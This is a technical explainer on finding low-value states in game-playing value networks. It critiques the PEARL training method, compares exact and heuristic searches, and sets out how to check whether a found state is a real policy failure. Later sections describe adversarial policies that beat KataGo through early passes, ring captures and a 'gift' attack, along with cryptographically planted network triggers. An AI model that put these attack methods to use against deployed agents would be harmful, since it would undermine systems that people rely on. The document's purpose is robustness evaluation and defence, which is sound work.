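With output weights, eleven states tie for the best score, so the solver may return any of them: the all-zero state, the five single vertices and the five pairs that reach the true minimum. With the objective as printed, the all-zero state alone has the best score, even though its real value is the highest of the eleven. Counting the last layer once instead of twice would halve the numbers in the last column without changing their order.

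A more basic problem is that the printed version omits the weights of the value output. If all those weights were −1, minimizing the sum of the last layer's outputs would search for the state with the highest prediction. The program that produced the Go and checkers states may have included the weights, but this is unclear from the paper.

Multiplying the added sum by some other number λ doesn't make the program work on this network. For λ below 1, the vertex units have a negative coefficient and the program has no finite minimum. For λ above 1, the all-zero state is the only solution.

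Putting an upper limit on each ReLU variable, as the linear relaxation used in exact search already does, lets the program minimize v directly, without the added sum. For a vertex unit the limit is sᵢ/2, which is 0 when sᵢ = 0 and 1/2 when sᵢ = 1, the same as the real unit's output. As long as the state consists of zeros and ones, this program finds the true minimum, −α/2, on every graph without binary variables for the ReLUs. It can still take exponential time, because choosing the vertices is the hard part.

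On a trained network, the limits will usually be too loose to give an exact answer, but the program's minimum is still a certified lower bound. The relaxed program of Velasquez and colleagues bounds only v + Σ r, which barely constrains v when the ReLU outputs can add up to hundreds.

### Checking the states it returns

Whatever the solver reports, it is safest to run each state it returns through the real network, which takes a fraction of a second and gives the actual prediction. In the example with three second-layer ReLUs, this would replace the solver's value of 0 with the true value of 0.6.

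It also makes sense to run the network on more than one state and keep the lowest prediction. Integer programming solvers usually find many valid boards before their final answer, and most solvers can save them. Running the network on all of these boards takes little compute. For the five-vertex ring with output weights, checking all eleven tied states would find the minimum of −1, but larger problems can have far too many ties to list.

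Velasquez and colleagues don't compare their generated states with a certified lower bound, or with the true minimum on a board small enough to enumerate, so even the real prediction for a state doesn't show how close the program came to the minimum.

### Training agents on the generated states

Velasquez and colleagues call their training method PEARL (Pathological Ensemble of Actions for Reinforcement Learning). They tested it on seven-by-seven Go and on checkers with two kinds of agent. One was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy in small steps toward moves that led to better results than expected. The other used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations before each move and uses the network to evaluate them, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero.

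Each agent played one million moves against itself, not counting moves explored only during MCTS. After every game, the program trained the network on ten randomly chosen game records from a store of the latest 100,000 states. The conventional agents always started from the standard position, while the PEARL agents started every third game from a generated low-value state. The relaxed program produced these states five at a time. When those were used up, it ran again with the network's current weights, so the states could change as the network learned.

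A PEARL agent has two networks. The second one played the games that began in generated states and learned from them. In evaluation games against conventional agents, PEARL agents ran both networks on each position and followed the policy of whichever predicted the higher value. These games all began from the standard position, and the agents took turns moving first.

The PEARL agents won 14.9% more games than their opponents with PPO, averaged over 16 evaluation rounds, and 15.9% more with MCTS, averaged over 9 rounds. It isn't clear whether these are relative differences or percentage points. If no games were drawn, a relative difference of 14.9% would mean winning about 53.5% of games, and a difference of 14.9 percentage points would mean about 57.5%. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these averages.

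### What could explain the extra wins

PEARL differs from conventional training in three ways: some games start from unusual positions, those positions have low predicted values, and the agent has a second network. The comparison can't separate their effects, because Velasquez and colleagues don't report results for an agent trained from random valid positions or for one with two conventionally trained networks.

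Varied starting positions can make a large difference even when they aren't chosen for their low value. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) introduced Go-Exploit, a modified AlphaZero that starts many training games from positions picked uniformly at random from earlier games or searches. They compared four versions of it with ordinary AlphaZero, using 30 training runs for each. A third of the way through training, the four versions won 75% to 80% of their nine-by-nine Go games against AlphaZero, and at the end they won 64% to 67%.

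Trudeau and Bowling attribute part of the gain to shorter games. A game that starts halfway through ends sooner, so the same number of moves produces more finished games. Each finished game gives the value network another independent result to learn from. In nine-by-nine Go, their method completed over 147 games per training step, compared with about 75 for AlphaZero. PEARL also had a fixed number of moves, so it may have benefited in the same way.

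The advantage of random starts may not last. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents for nine-by-nine Go, ten-by-ten Othello and eleven-by-eleven Hex. Go-Exploit was ahead of AlphaZero early in training, but its lead shrank as both improved. Their Go agents trained on 48 million positions. PEARL's agents played one million moves on a smaller board, so PEARL's gain might also fade with more training.

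Tsai and colleagues also tested a more selective way to choose starting positions. They looked for positions with high regret, which they define as the average squared difference between the agent's evaluations from that position onward and the final result. If the agent loses a game (a result of −1) after rating its chances at −0.95 throughout, the regret is 0.05² = 0.0025, and the agent has little to learn. If it had rated them at 0.8, the regret would be 1.8² = 3.24. A low-value state that really is lost has low regret, so PEARL may spend many games on positions that its network already evaluates correctly.

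Starting about half of the training games from high-regret positions, and the rest from the standard opening, produced final ratings that averaged 77 Elo points above AlphaZero's and 89 above Go-Exploit's. A 77-point lead corresponds to scoring about 61% in direct play. Further training with this method also raised an already strong Go network's win rate against the open-source program KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while AlphaZero and Go-Exploit stayed at about 70%. Choosing starting positions carefully can therefore improve on random starts, but these results support choosing them by prediction error rather than by low value.

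The second network is another possible explanation. Lan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search*, combined a small and a large network in one search and beat single-network programs at the board game NoGo. Unlike PEARL's rule, their method divides the work between a fast network and an accurate one, but it shows that a second network can make an agent stronger without special starting positions.

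PEARL's rule for choosing between its networks also has a drawback. If both predictions are accurate, following the higher one means following the better policy. But the larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls maximization bias. Suppose both policies have a true value of 0 in some position, and each network's prediction is independently 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, with equal probability. The higher prediction is 0.3 three times out of four and −0.3 otherwise, for an average of 0.15. PEARL's second network learned from games that began in generated states, so it may have trained on few ordinary openings. If it overrates them, the agent will follow it in the positions where it has had the least training.

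A fairer test would give every agent two networks and the same number of moves. One agent would start every game from the standard position, another would start every third game from a random valid board, and the last would start every third game from a generated low-value state. Comparing the last two agents would measure how much the low values contribute. The random boards should have about as many pieces as the generated ones, since otherwise the games might differ in length.

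Some of the evaluation games should also start from low-value states that the agents haven't trained on. Velasquez and colleagues wanted their second network to help in such states, but games that start from the standard position test this only if play reaches one.

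## Heuristic search and how to tell whether it works

A heuristic search looks for low-value states without proving that no lower ones exist. It may follow the slope of the network's output downhill, or make small changes to a board and keep the ones that lower its value. These methods are fast and easy to program, but they can stop far above the minimum. The result alone doesn't show whether this has happened, so finding out requires tests.

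### Gradient descent with many starts

Projected gradient descent treats every input as a number between 0 and 1, even if the rules require whole numbers:

1. Choose a random starting value for each input.
2. Compute the gradient of v at the current point.
3. Move each input a small step in the direction that lowers v. Set any input that leaves the range back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the point stops moving or the budget runs out.
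5. Round the result to a valid state, run the network on it and record the value.
6. Start again from a new random point, and at the end keep the state with the lowest recorded value.

Computing one gradient takes about as much work as a few runs of the network and gives the slope with respect to every input. A graphics processor can run the search from thousands of starting points in parallel. If the network ends in tanh, the search should minimize the sum that goes into the tanh. Where the output is −0.99, the tanh multiplies every slope by about 0.02, so the search would slow sharply as it reached low values.

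The step size matters a lot. *Differentiable Quadratic Optimization For The Maximum Independent Set Problem* (Alkhouri, Le Denmat and colleagues, 2025) used descent to look for independent sets in five random graphs with 100 vertices. Doubling the step size from 0.0001 to 0.0002 cut the average set from 6.7 vertices to none, because the search overshot and ended with every input at 0. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, prevented this, and the average fell only from 6.9 to 6.3.

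### Rounding to a valid state

In checkers, a program can look at the four entries for each dark square and place the piece with the largest entry if that entry is above 1/2. If a side then has more than 12 pieces, the program removes those with the smallest entries until 12 remain. For more complicated rules, an integer program can find the valid state closest to the fractional one. It includes the rules but not the network, so it is usually quick to solve.

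Velasquez and colleagues rejected gradient methods because they may produce invalid states. Rounding makes the state valid, but the rounded state can have a much higher value than the fractional one. For example, two ReLUs can compute |x − 1/2|, which is lowest at x = 1/2 and highest at 0 and 1, the only values allowed on a board. It therefore makes sense to start from the rounded state and improve it with a search that stays on valid boards.

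### Searching over boards directly

Local search starts from a valid state, runs the network on every state one small change away, moves to the one with the lowest value and repeats until no change lowers the value. The changes don't have to be moves in the game. On a seven-by-seven Go board with 20 stones, the search can remove or recolor any stone (40 changes), add a stone of either color to any of the 29 empty points (58 changes) or move any stone to an empty point (580 changes). A program can discard any of the 678 resulting boards that break the rules and evaluate the rest in a single batch. The search needs no rounding and uses only the network's outputs.

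Greedy search stops at the first state that no single change improves, even if a lower-valued state exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing can escape such states. It proposes random changes, accepts every one that lowers the value, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T starts high and falls over time. At T = 0.1 the search accepts an increase of 0.1 about 37% of the time, and at T = 0.02 less than 1% of the time.

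Evolutionary search keeps a population of boards. Each round, it discards the boards with the highest values and creates new ones by combining pairs of survivors, for example by joining the left half of one to the right half of the other. It then makes a few random changes to each new board. This can work well if the value depends on separate patterns in different parts of the board, because a new board can get one from each survivor.

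Simulated annealing and evolutionary algorithms are the natural choices when gradients are unavailable. This happens when the searcher can query a network but can't see its weights, or wants to minimize the evaluation after a tree search instead of the network's raw prediction.

When gradients are available, they can also guide changes to a board, because the gradient for each entry gives a rough estimate of how changing that entry would affect the value. *On the Dataless Training of Neural Networks* (Velasquez, Jha and Alkhouri, 2025) describes iSCO, which combines this idea with annealing. iSCO uses gradients to compare many possible changes, makes several at once, and then accepts or rejects the result. Its performance depends on the starting temperature and how quickly the temperature falls.

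### Two failures on the proof's network

Gradient descent can fail on the independent-set network f from the hardness proof. If every input is below 1/2, all the vertex units are off, and so are all the edge units, because any two inputs sum to less than 1. The output and its gradient are both 0 throughout this region, so a search that starts from an empty board or from small random numbers never moves.

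If each input starts at a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, the starting point lies in this region with probability 2^(−n), which is tiny for a large graph. But a milder version of the problem affects almost every start. When an input is below 1/2, its vertex unit is off and only edge units can affect it. Edge units can only lower it, so gradient descent never raises an input that starts below 1/2. It can therefore reach a particular largest independent set only if the inputs for all α of the set's vertices start above 1/2. This has probability 2^(−α), or about one in a billion for α = 30.

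Descent can also stop at a local minimum, a point that is lower than everything near it but not the lowest overall. This happens on a star, a graph whose only edges join a center vertex to each of four leaves. The four leaves form the largest independent set, so the minimum is −2. The state with the center at 1 and the leaves at 0 has a value of −0.5. From there, lowering the center by a small amount ε raises the value by ε, and raising a leaf by ε raises the value by 5ε. Doing both doesn't lower the value either, so descent stops.

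If the steps are small, every start with the center above 1/2 and all the leaves below 1/2 ends at this state. Every start with the center below 1/2 and all the leaves above 1/2 reaches the minimum. Each case covers one start in 32, so a hundred random starts have at least a 95% chance of finding the minimum. But with 30 leaves, the minimum is −15, the trap still has a value of −0.5, and at most about one start in a billion reaches the minimum.

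Local search that only adds or removes one vertex at a time also gets stuck at the center. Swapping the center for a leaf keeps the value at −0.5, and the search can then add the other leaves one by one, so it is worth accepting some changes that leave the value the same. Annealing can also escape by removing the center, which raises the value by 0.5.

Alkhouri and colleagues made two changes in 2022 that reduce these problems. First, they gave vertices with few neighbors higher starting values. On the star, this puts the leaves near 1 and the center near 0, and descent goes straight to the minimum. It doesn't help on the five-vertex ring, because every vertex there has two neighbors. Second, they added a unit for every pair of vertices *without* an edge, which subtracts max(0, sᵢ + sⱼ − 1) from the output. A vertex's input of 0.4 can now rise if a non-neighbor has an input above 0.6. However,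 the region where all inputs are below 1/2 is still flat, and descent can still get stuck at the center of the star.

### From ReLUs to a quadratic function

The 2025 method replaces the ReLU network with a quadratic function:

q(s) = −Σ sᵢ + γ Σ sᵢsⱼ − γ′ Σ sᵢsⱼ

The first sum runs over the vertices, the second over the edges and the third over the pairs without an edge. Choosing both ends of an edge adds a penalty of γ, and choosing two vertices that aren't neighbors adds a bonus of γ′. When every input is 0, the slope with respect to each input is −1, so the flat region is gone.

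Gradient search can still get trapped. Alkhouri and colleagues proved that if γ is large enough, every maximal independent set is a local minimum of q. An independent set is maximal if no other vertex can be added to it, so the center of the star forms a maximal set by itself. *Differentiable Repairability & Mutations for Scalable Combinatorial Optimization* (Sun, Alkhouri and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the version without the γ′ term, gradient search can't leave a maximal set even if removing one vertex would make room for two others.

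They set a random fraction of the inputs to 0 whenever the search gets stuck, then continue. On the star, a reset that includes the center leaves every input at 0. All five inputs then start to rise, but the center has four rising neighbors and each leaf has only one, so the center soon falls back to 0 while the leaves continue to 1. The same reset would fail on the ReLU network because it would put the search in the flat region.

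This fix is possible because the goal is to find an independent set, so any function with the right minimum works. Someone searching a trained value network for its lowest-value state has to minimize that network itself, so good results for the quadratic function don't show that descent would do equally well on ReLU networks.

### How well gradient search finds independent sets

The minimum of f is −α/2, so the size of the independent set that a search finds measures how close the search came to the minimum. If the set is ten vertices smaller than the largest possible, the value found is 5 above the minimum.

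In 2022 Alkhouri and colleagues tested their gradient method on nine social and citation networks with 2,708 to 82,168 vertices. They mainly compared it with ReduMIS, a specialized program that simplifies the graph and then combines evolutionary and local search. The two methods found sets of the same size on five networks. The gradient method's set was one vertex larger on one network and one to three vertices smaller on the other three. On random graphs with 100 to 350 vertices, the gradient method matched or beat both ReduMIS and the commercial integer programming solver CPLEX, though each score is an average over only two graphs.

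These scores reflect other techniques besides gradient descent. The method split large graphs into communities, improved its solutions by local search and repeatedly re-solved parts of the graph. On sparse graphs, it first used a linear program to identify vertices that belong in the solution.

The 2025 paper includes a direct comparison with one start per graph, on ten random graphs with 100 vertices and 500 edges. The ReLU method found 27.4 vertices on average in 24 seconds, and the quadratic method found 29.9 in 0.7 seconds. With many starts, the quadratic method did well on several larger benchmarks:

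- On 128 random graphs with 700 to 800 vertices, it averaged 45.1 vertices, compared with 44.9 for ReduMIS. The integer programming solver Gurobi reached 39.1 with a limit of 30 seconds per graph. Without the γ′ term, the quadratic method reached only 40.4.
- On 500 sparser graphs with up to 1,347 vertices, it averaged 425.1, slightly below the 426.0 that both ReduMIS and Gurobi found.
- On 61 standard test graphs with known optima, it reached the optimum on 48 in the table of results (the text gives 49) and ReduMIS on 58. Each had 30 seconds per graph.

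An independent benchmark was less favorable. Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, compared the quadratic method with ReduMIS, iSCO and a simple greedy rule. The greedy rule picks the vertex with the fewest neighbors, deletes it and its neighbors from the graph, and repeats. The table gives the average size of the sets found in random graphs where vertices have ten neighbors on average:

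| Vertices | Greedy | Quadratic | iSCO | ReduMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.3 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.5 |
| 1,000 | 303.3 | 310.0 | 315.6 | 316.1 |
| 3,000 | 907.1 | 923.3 | 950.9 | 954.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,999.9 | 2,569.8 | 3,149.9 | 3,173.6 |

On graphs with 100 vertices, the quadratic method was as good as any. At 10,000 vertices, it fell 19% short of ReduMIS and did worse than the greedy rule. iSCO, which also uses gradients but changes whole entries and anneals, stayed within 1% of ReduMIS. ReduMIS ran on a single processor thread for up to 24 hours, while the quadratic method and iSCO each had a graphics processor for up to 96 hours.

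Adding local search afterward helped only a little. On graphs with 3,000 vertices and an average of 30 neighbors per vertex, it raised the quadratic method's average from 464.3 to 469.8, while ReduMIS averaged 493.1.

Some of the shortfall may be due to tuning. Wu and colleagues warn that the quadratic method is sensitive to its settings and that a longer search for good ones might improve it. On random graphs with 3,000 vertices and about 300 neighbors each, they measured an average of 69.3. The method's developers tuned it on one of ten similar graphs and got 76.5 in 30 seconds. The ranking also depends on the time limit, since ReduMIS got 61.5 in the same 30 seconds but 80.8 in the independent benchmark, where it had much more time.

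Sun and colleagues report that gradient search with their random resets either beats the leading heuristics or finds solutions faster, especially on large graphs. They tested it on graphs with up to 40,000 vertices. No theory yet predicts when any of these methods will succeed, and the 2025 survey by Velasquez and colleagues lists this as an open question.

### Does NP-hardness justify a heuristic?

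Velasquez and colleagues justify their relaxed program with the hardness theorem. They argue that because the problem is NP-hard, it probably has no polynomial-time solution, so they use a practical method without a guarantee. The first half of this argument is sound, since it would be unreasonable to reject a method because it can't find the minimum of every network in polynomial time when probably no method can.

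But the argument applies equally well to any method, including picking a board at random. It is a reason to accept a method that has no guarantee, but it isn't evidence that the states the method returns have low values. And because the theorem is about the worst case, it doesn't show that an exact search would have failed on the network in question.

The theorem makes testing more important, because a proof can't replace it as it could for an easy problem. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding the minimum or even getting close to it, so the only way to justify a heuristic is to measure how it performs.

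### Evidence that a search works

The most direct test is to run the heuristic on networks whose minimum is known. One can train a network of the same design on a smaller board, evaluate every position, and measure how often the heuristic finds the lowest value. This is feasible for four-by-four Go, which has only about 43 million arrangements of stones. For checkers, the test could use positions with only a few pieces.

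A method that works on small cases may not work on large ones, as the table of independent sets shows. Someone who had tested the quadratic method only on graphs with 100 vertices would have found nothing wrong with it. Testing several sizes is better because it shows whether the results get worse as the size grows.

Planting a minimum lets a tester check the search at full size. The tester picks a board, adds a single ReLU to the network so that this board has the lowest value, and checks whether the search finds it. Suppose the chosen board has k entries equal to 1. For any board, let A be the number of 1s in those k positions and B the number of 1s elsewhere. The unit max(0, A − B − k + r) outputs r on the chosen board and one less for each entry that differs, down to zero. With an output weight of −c/r, it lowers the chosen board's value by c.

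If r = 1, the unit affects only the chosen board, and a search that relies on the values of other boards can find that board only by luck. A larger r creates a wider dip around the board. The tester can vary r to measure how wide a dip must be for the search to find it reliably. A trained network's natural minimum may be easier or harder to find than a planted one, so it makes sense to plant several kinds.

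Some of the standard test graphs for independent sets work this way. Brockington and Culberson hid a large solution in each of their "brock" graphs so that a vertex's number of neighbors doesn't reveal whether it belongs to the solution. The quadratic method was tested on six of these graphs. It found the hidden optimum in one, and ReduMIS found it in four. In the largest, with 800 vertices, the optimum is 23, and the two methods found solutions of size 20 and 21.

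Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence. If 1,000 independent random starts all lead to the same state, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of starts lead to a state with a lower value. But this doesn't limit how much lower that value could be. On the star with 30 leaves, almost every start misses a minimum of −15.

It also helps to count the end states that appear only once. If 200 of 1,000 runs end in a state that no other run reached, the Good-Turing estimate gives the next run roughly a 20% chance of ending somewhere new. Such a search is still reaching new end states, even if its best value has stopped improving.

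A long plateau doesn't prove that the search is done. When Alkhouri and colleagues searched the 128 random graphs with 700 to 800 vertices, the average size of the best set found rose from 39.3 after one batch of starts to 44.5 after 50, and stayed at 45.078 from batch 330 to batch 390. By batch 500, the search had found four more vertices across all the graphs. The starts weren't independent, because each new batch began near the best set found so far.

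Comparing a heuristic with simple methods can quickly show whether it is poor. Wu and colleagues point out that most papers on AI-inspired methods for independent sets omit a comparison with the greedy rule, which beat several of the methods they tested. In a search for low-value states, a fair comparison would give random sampling and plain local search the same computing time as the proposed method.

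All of these tests leave some doubt about the network at hand. A small optimality gap removes that doubt, regardless of the heuristic or its starting point. For large networks, the certified lower bound may be too loose to help, leaving the other tests as the best evidence available.

### When a low value is enough

Training doesn't need the exact minimum, which changes as soon as the network learns from it. The network is likely to learn more from a varied set of low-value states than from the single lowest-value state. Restarts are also useful because runs that end in different states provide this variety.

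A low value is also enough for someone looking for examples of failure. If play from a state with a predicted value of −0.7 exposes a mistake in the policy, the mistake is real even if another state has a value of −0.9.

A safety claim needs a certified lower bound, because a heuristic may have missed a state with a lower value. Comparing two policies by the lowest values a heuristic finds is risky for the same reason. Suppose the search reaches −0.6 for policy A and −0.8 for policy B. A might be more robust, or its true minimum might be −0.95 and the search missed it because A's network has more flat regions where gradient descent gets stuck. Someone who trained policies to score well on this test could end up with networks that are harder to search instead of policies that play better. Running several kinds of search on both networks lowers the risk, but only bounds can show which policy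 has the higher minimum.

### What an empty search shows

A search may find no states below some threshold because none exist or because it missed them. Testing the search on planted minima gives some indication of how likely it is to find such a state when one exists. If the search finds 95 of 100 planted states, then finding nothing in the original network is much stronger evidence that no such state exists than if it had found only 10.

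Random sampling can bound the fraction of valid states that have low values. If none of N random valid states has a value below t, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in N of all valid states do. After a million such samples on a seven-by-seven Go board, up to about 7 × 10¹⁷ states could still have values below t, if almost all of the 2.4 × 10²³ arrangements were valid. The bound is reassuring if states come up at random, but an opponent who chooses the states makes it much less useful.

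When the heuristic search finds no counterexample, Yang and colleagues run formal verification with an exact solver to check whether any exist. If the solver finds one, they retrain the network on it and return to the heuristic search. They repeat this until the solver proves that none are left.

Weak searches have made trained policies look more robust than they were. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that alter an agent's observations by a limited amount at each step. They proved that four common types of heuristic attack can miss the strongest one. Many of these attacks only try to stop the agent from taking its best action at the current step, while the strongest attack may steer the agent toward a trap over many steps. Their method learns which way to push the policy. On Atari games and simulated robots, it did more damage than earlier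 attacks, so surviving those attacks was weak evidence that an agent was robust.

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a network can plant triggers that no efficient search will find. If a search of such a network finds no triggers, that is almost no evidence that there are none.

### Why hardness doesn't stop attackers

A policy's weaknesses can be easy to exploit even though finding its minimum-value state is NP-hard. An attacker needs only some state in which the policy fails badly, and can try one method after another until something works.

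NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, so the theorem also doesn't show that a typical network is hard to search. Encryption relies on a stronger assumption, that certain problems are hard for almost every randomly chosen key. Deciding whether a small change to an input can cause a bad output is NP-hard too, yet Huang and colleagues made their Atari policies perform worse with just one gradient calculation per image.

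Hardness is a bigger obstacle for the defender than for the attacker. An attacker who finds a failure can easily confirm it by running the policy, but a defender who wants to rule out all failures has to account for every allowed state, which may take exponential time.

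## Checking whether a low-value state is a real failure of the policy

A low predicted value shows a fault in the policy only if the agent could have done better from that state. There are three other explanations: play may never reach the state, the prediction may be wrong, or the position may be lost for any player. It makes sense to check them in that order, because the first check mostly requires knowing the rules, the second requires playing many games, and the third requires a stronger player than the agent. Finding some of the worst failures requires a different kind of search, because the network gives those states a high value.

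### Can play reach the state?

A valid state obeys the rules about what a board may look like. A reachable state is one that legal moves can produce from the start of the game. Velasquez and colleagues describe constraints for valid boards, but they don't describe a check that those boards are reachable.

In checkers, a board can follow the rules for where pieces may stand and still be unreachable. Suppose White's twelve men stand on their starting squares and Black has only a king, in the middle of the board. This board has no more than 12 pieces a side, at most one piece per square, nothing on the light squares and no men on the far rows, but no game can reach it. Men never move backward, so White hasn't moved yet. Black therefore can't have lost eleven men, and can't have gained a king in the one turn it may have had.

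The agent's own policy makes more states unreachable. In tic-tac-toe, an agent that plays crosses and always opens in the center will never face a board with a nought there, though other players might.

A tester can show that a state is reachable by finding one game that leads to it, but showing that no such game exists can be much harder. The tester can avoid this problem by searching only among positions from recorded games, or by searching over the opponent's moves instead of over boards.

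Hè, Jin and Apostolaki took the second approach for programs that control computer networks in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026). They point out that a gradient attack on the controller Sage can change its 69 inputs independently, so the resulting state may combine a high delivery rate with massive packet loss on an uncongested link, which no real link can produce. They instead search over sequences of bandwidth, delay and loss, and run the controller under each one, so every state they find is reachable.

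### Is the prediction right?

We can check a prediction by starting many games from the state, letting the policy play them out and averaging the returns. Suppose the network predicts −0.9 and the policy wins 100 of 400 games and loses the rest. The average return is −0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.58 to −0.42, so the prediction was too low.

The games have to differ from one another. If the agent and its opponent both always play their top-ranked move, all 400 games will be identical. The choice of opponent also matters, because a network trained on self-play predicts results against a copy of the agent. A stronger opponent may lower the return even if the network has made no error.

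If training discounted the rewards, the test must discount them too. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a guaranteed loss 30 moves away has a value of −0.74, so a prediction of −0.74 could be exactly right even though the agent loses every game.

A search for the lowest prediction also tends to pick states whose predictions are too low, because the lowest of several noisy estimates is likely to be an underestimate. The actual returns from these states will therefore often be better than the network predicted. The same bias arises if a tester plays games from 50 states and reports the one with the worst average, so the tester needs to play new games from that state to estimate its value.

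A wrong prediction is a fault in the value network. It can hurt a program that uses the predictions to choose moves, but it doesn't show whether the policy plays the position badly.

### Is the position lost for any player?

In the checkers example from Velasquez and colleagues, Black has fewer pieces and White's pieces are secure. Black's low value may be accurate, and a perfect player might also lose from this position.

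The loss due to the policy measures what the agent could have avoided. It is the best achievable return from a state minus the return the policy gets:

loss(s) = V\*(s) − V(s)

The difference V\*(s) − V(s) is usually called regret, where V\*(s) is the optimal value of the state and V(s) is its value under the agent's own policy. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) defines regret for a single run as the best expected return from the starting state minus the return the agent collected. Tsai and colleagues instead use "regret" to mean the error in the agent's evaluations.

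In the two boards below, the agent plays crosses and has to move:

```
Board A        Board B
O  .  O        X  X  .
.  .  X        O  O  .
O  X  X        .  O  X
```

On board A, the noughts threaten to complete the top row, the left column and a diagonal. The crosses can block only one of these and have no winning move, so they lose to any competent opponent. Board B is the example from the introduction, where the policy plays the winning move only half the time. Assume that the network predicts both values correctly:

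| | Predicted value | Return under the policy | Best achievable return | Loss due to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board A | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Board B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |

A search for the lowest value returns board A, where the agent's choice makes no difference. The policy's value on board B is positive, but it is 0.7 below the achievable value of 1.

A lost position can still be a clue to an earlier mistake. A perfect tic-tac-toe player never loses, so an agent that reached board A in a real game must have made a bad move before then. The tester can step back through the game to find the move at which the best achievable return fell.

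### Estimating the best achievable return

For tic-tac-toe, a computer can work out V\* exactly. In larger games, a stronger player can take over from the same state against the same opponent. If the stronger player averages 0.4 and the agent averages −0.5, the loss due to the policy is at least about 0.9, because the best possible player would do at least as well as the stronger player. If the stronger player also loses, the position may already be lost, or that player may be too weak to save it.

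Hè and colleagues built their search around this comparison. They note that tools for minimizing a controller's reward often find network outages in which no controller could do well, which is the same problem as the lost checkers position. Their program, REGUARD, looks for conditions in which the controller does much worse than the best of several alternatives. For Sage, which decides how fast a computer sends data, the alternatives were three standard methods, BBR, Cubic and NewReno.

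REGUARD found conditions in which Sage's performance was 63.8% below the best alternative, compared with 1.7% under normal conditions. For Park, which assigns jobs to servers, the gap in completion time was 43.5%, compared with 0.3%. In one case with plenty of bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage slowed down so sharply that it delivered 94% less data than BBR.

These gaps are examples of avoidable failure, but worse ones may exist. Hè and colleagues prove that the gap they find is within ε + δ of the worst one, where ε is the error of the search and δ is how far the best alternative falls short of the true optimum. Without limits on ε and δ, the worst gap could be much larger than the one found.

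The comparison may also be too demanding. It uses the best alternative for each scenario, chosen after the results are known, and perhaps no single method does that well in all of them. For the video-streaming controller Pensieve, the alternative is an "oracle" that plans several steps ahead. If the oracle has access to future bandwidth, as its name suggests, a controller without that information can't close the whole gap.

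### Failures with a high predicted value

Suppose that on board B the policy always plays the losing move in the bottom left, but the network predicts a value of 0.95. The return is −1 and the loss due to the policy is 2, the largest possible. A search for the lowest prediction would rank this board near the end of its list, and an alarm for predicted values below a threshold would also miss it.

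Such errors are likely where the agent has little experience. According to *FAR* (2026), which describes a method for learning from failed attempts, failure states often lie outside the training demonstrations, and an ordinary value network tends to overestimate their values. The same lack of experience may cause both the bad move and the high prediction.

The best-known example is from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program whose only goal was to beat the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

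Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. After they added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They then trained a second adversary against the protected version. It lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the group. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above the level of the best human players. With ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

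KataGo's value output typically gave it more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, then fell sharply, often just one move before the capture. A search for low predictions would therefore find positions where the group is already doomed and miss the earlier ones where KataGo could still have saved it.

The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, so KataGo could have avoided its defeats. With no draws, losing 97.3% of games gives KataGo an average return of about −0.95. A player who beat the adversary every time would have a return of 1, so KataGo's policy fell short of that by about 1.95 out of a possible 2. The positions were also reachable, because every game started from an empty board and the adversary made only legal moves.

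Wang and colleagues contrast this with an attack that adds two badly chosen moves to an existing position. One of those moves is KataGo's, and KataGo might never choose it. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves would also have easier ways to win.

Other programs share the weakness, and other attackers can exploit it. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games, then used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time.

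### Attempts to defend Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses and trained new adversaries against each. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions with ring-shaped groups to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

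The table gives the results along with those of the original attack. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Program attacked | Adversary | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions in training | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
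| The same | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | Larger ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

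In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training the adversary that uses this attack took 6% as much computation as training the KataGo network it beat.

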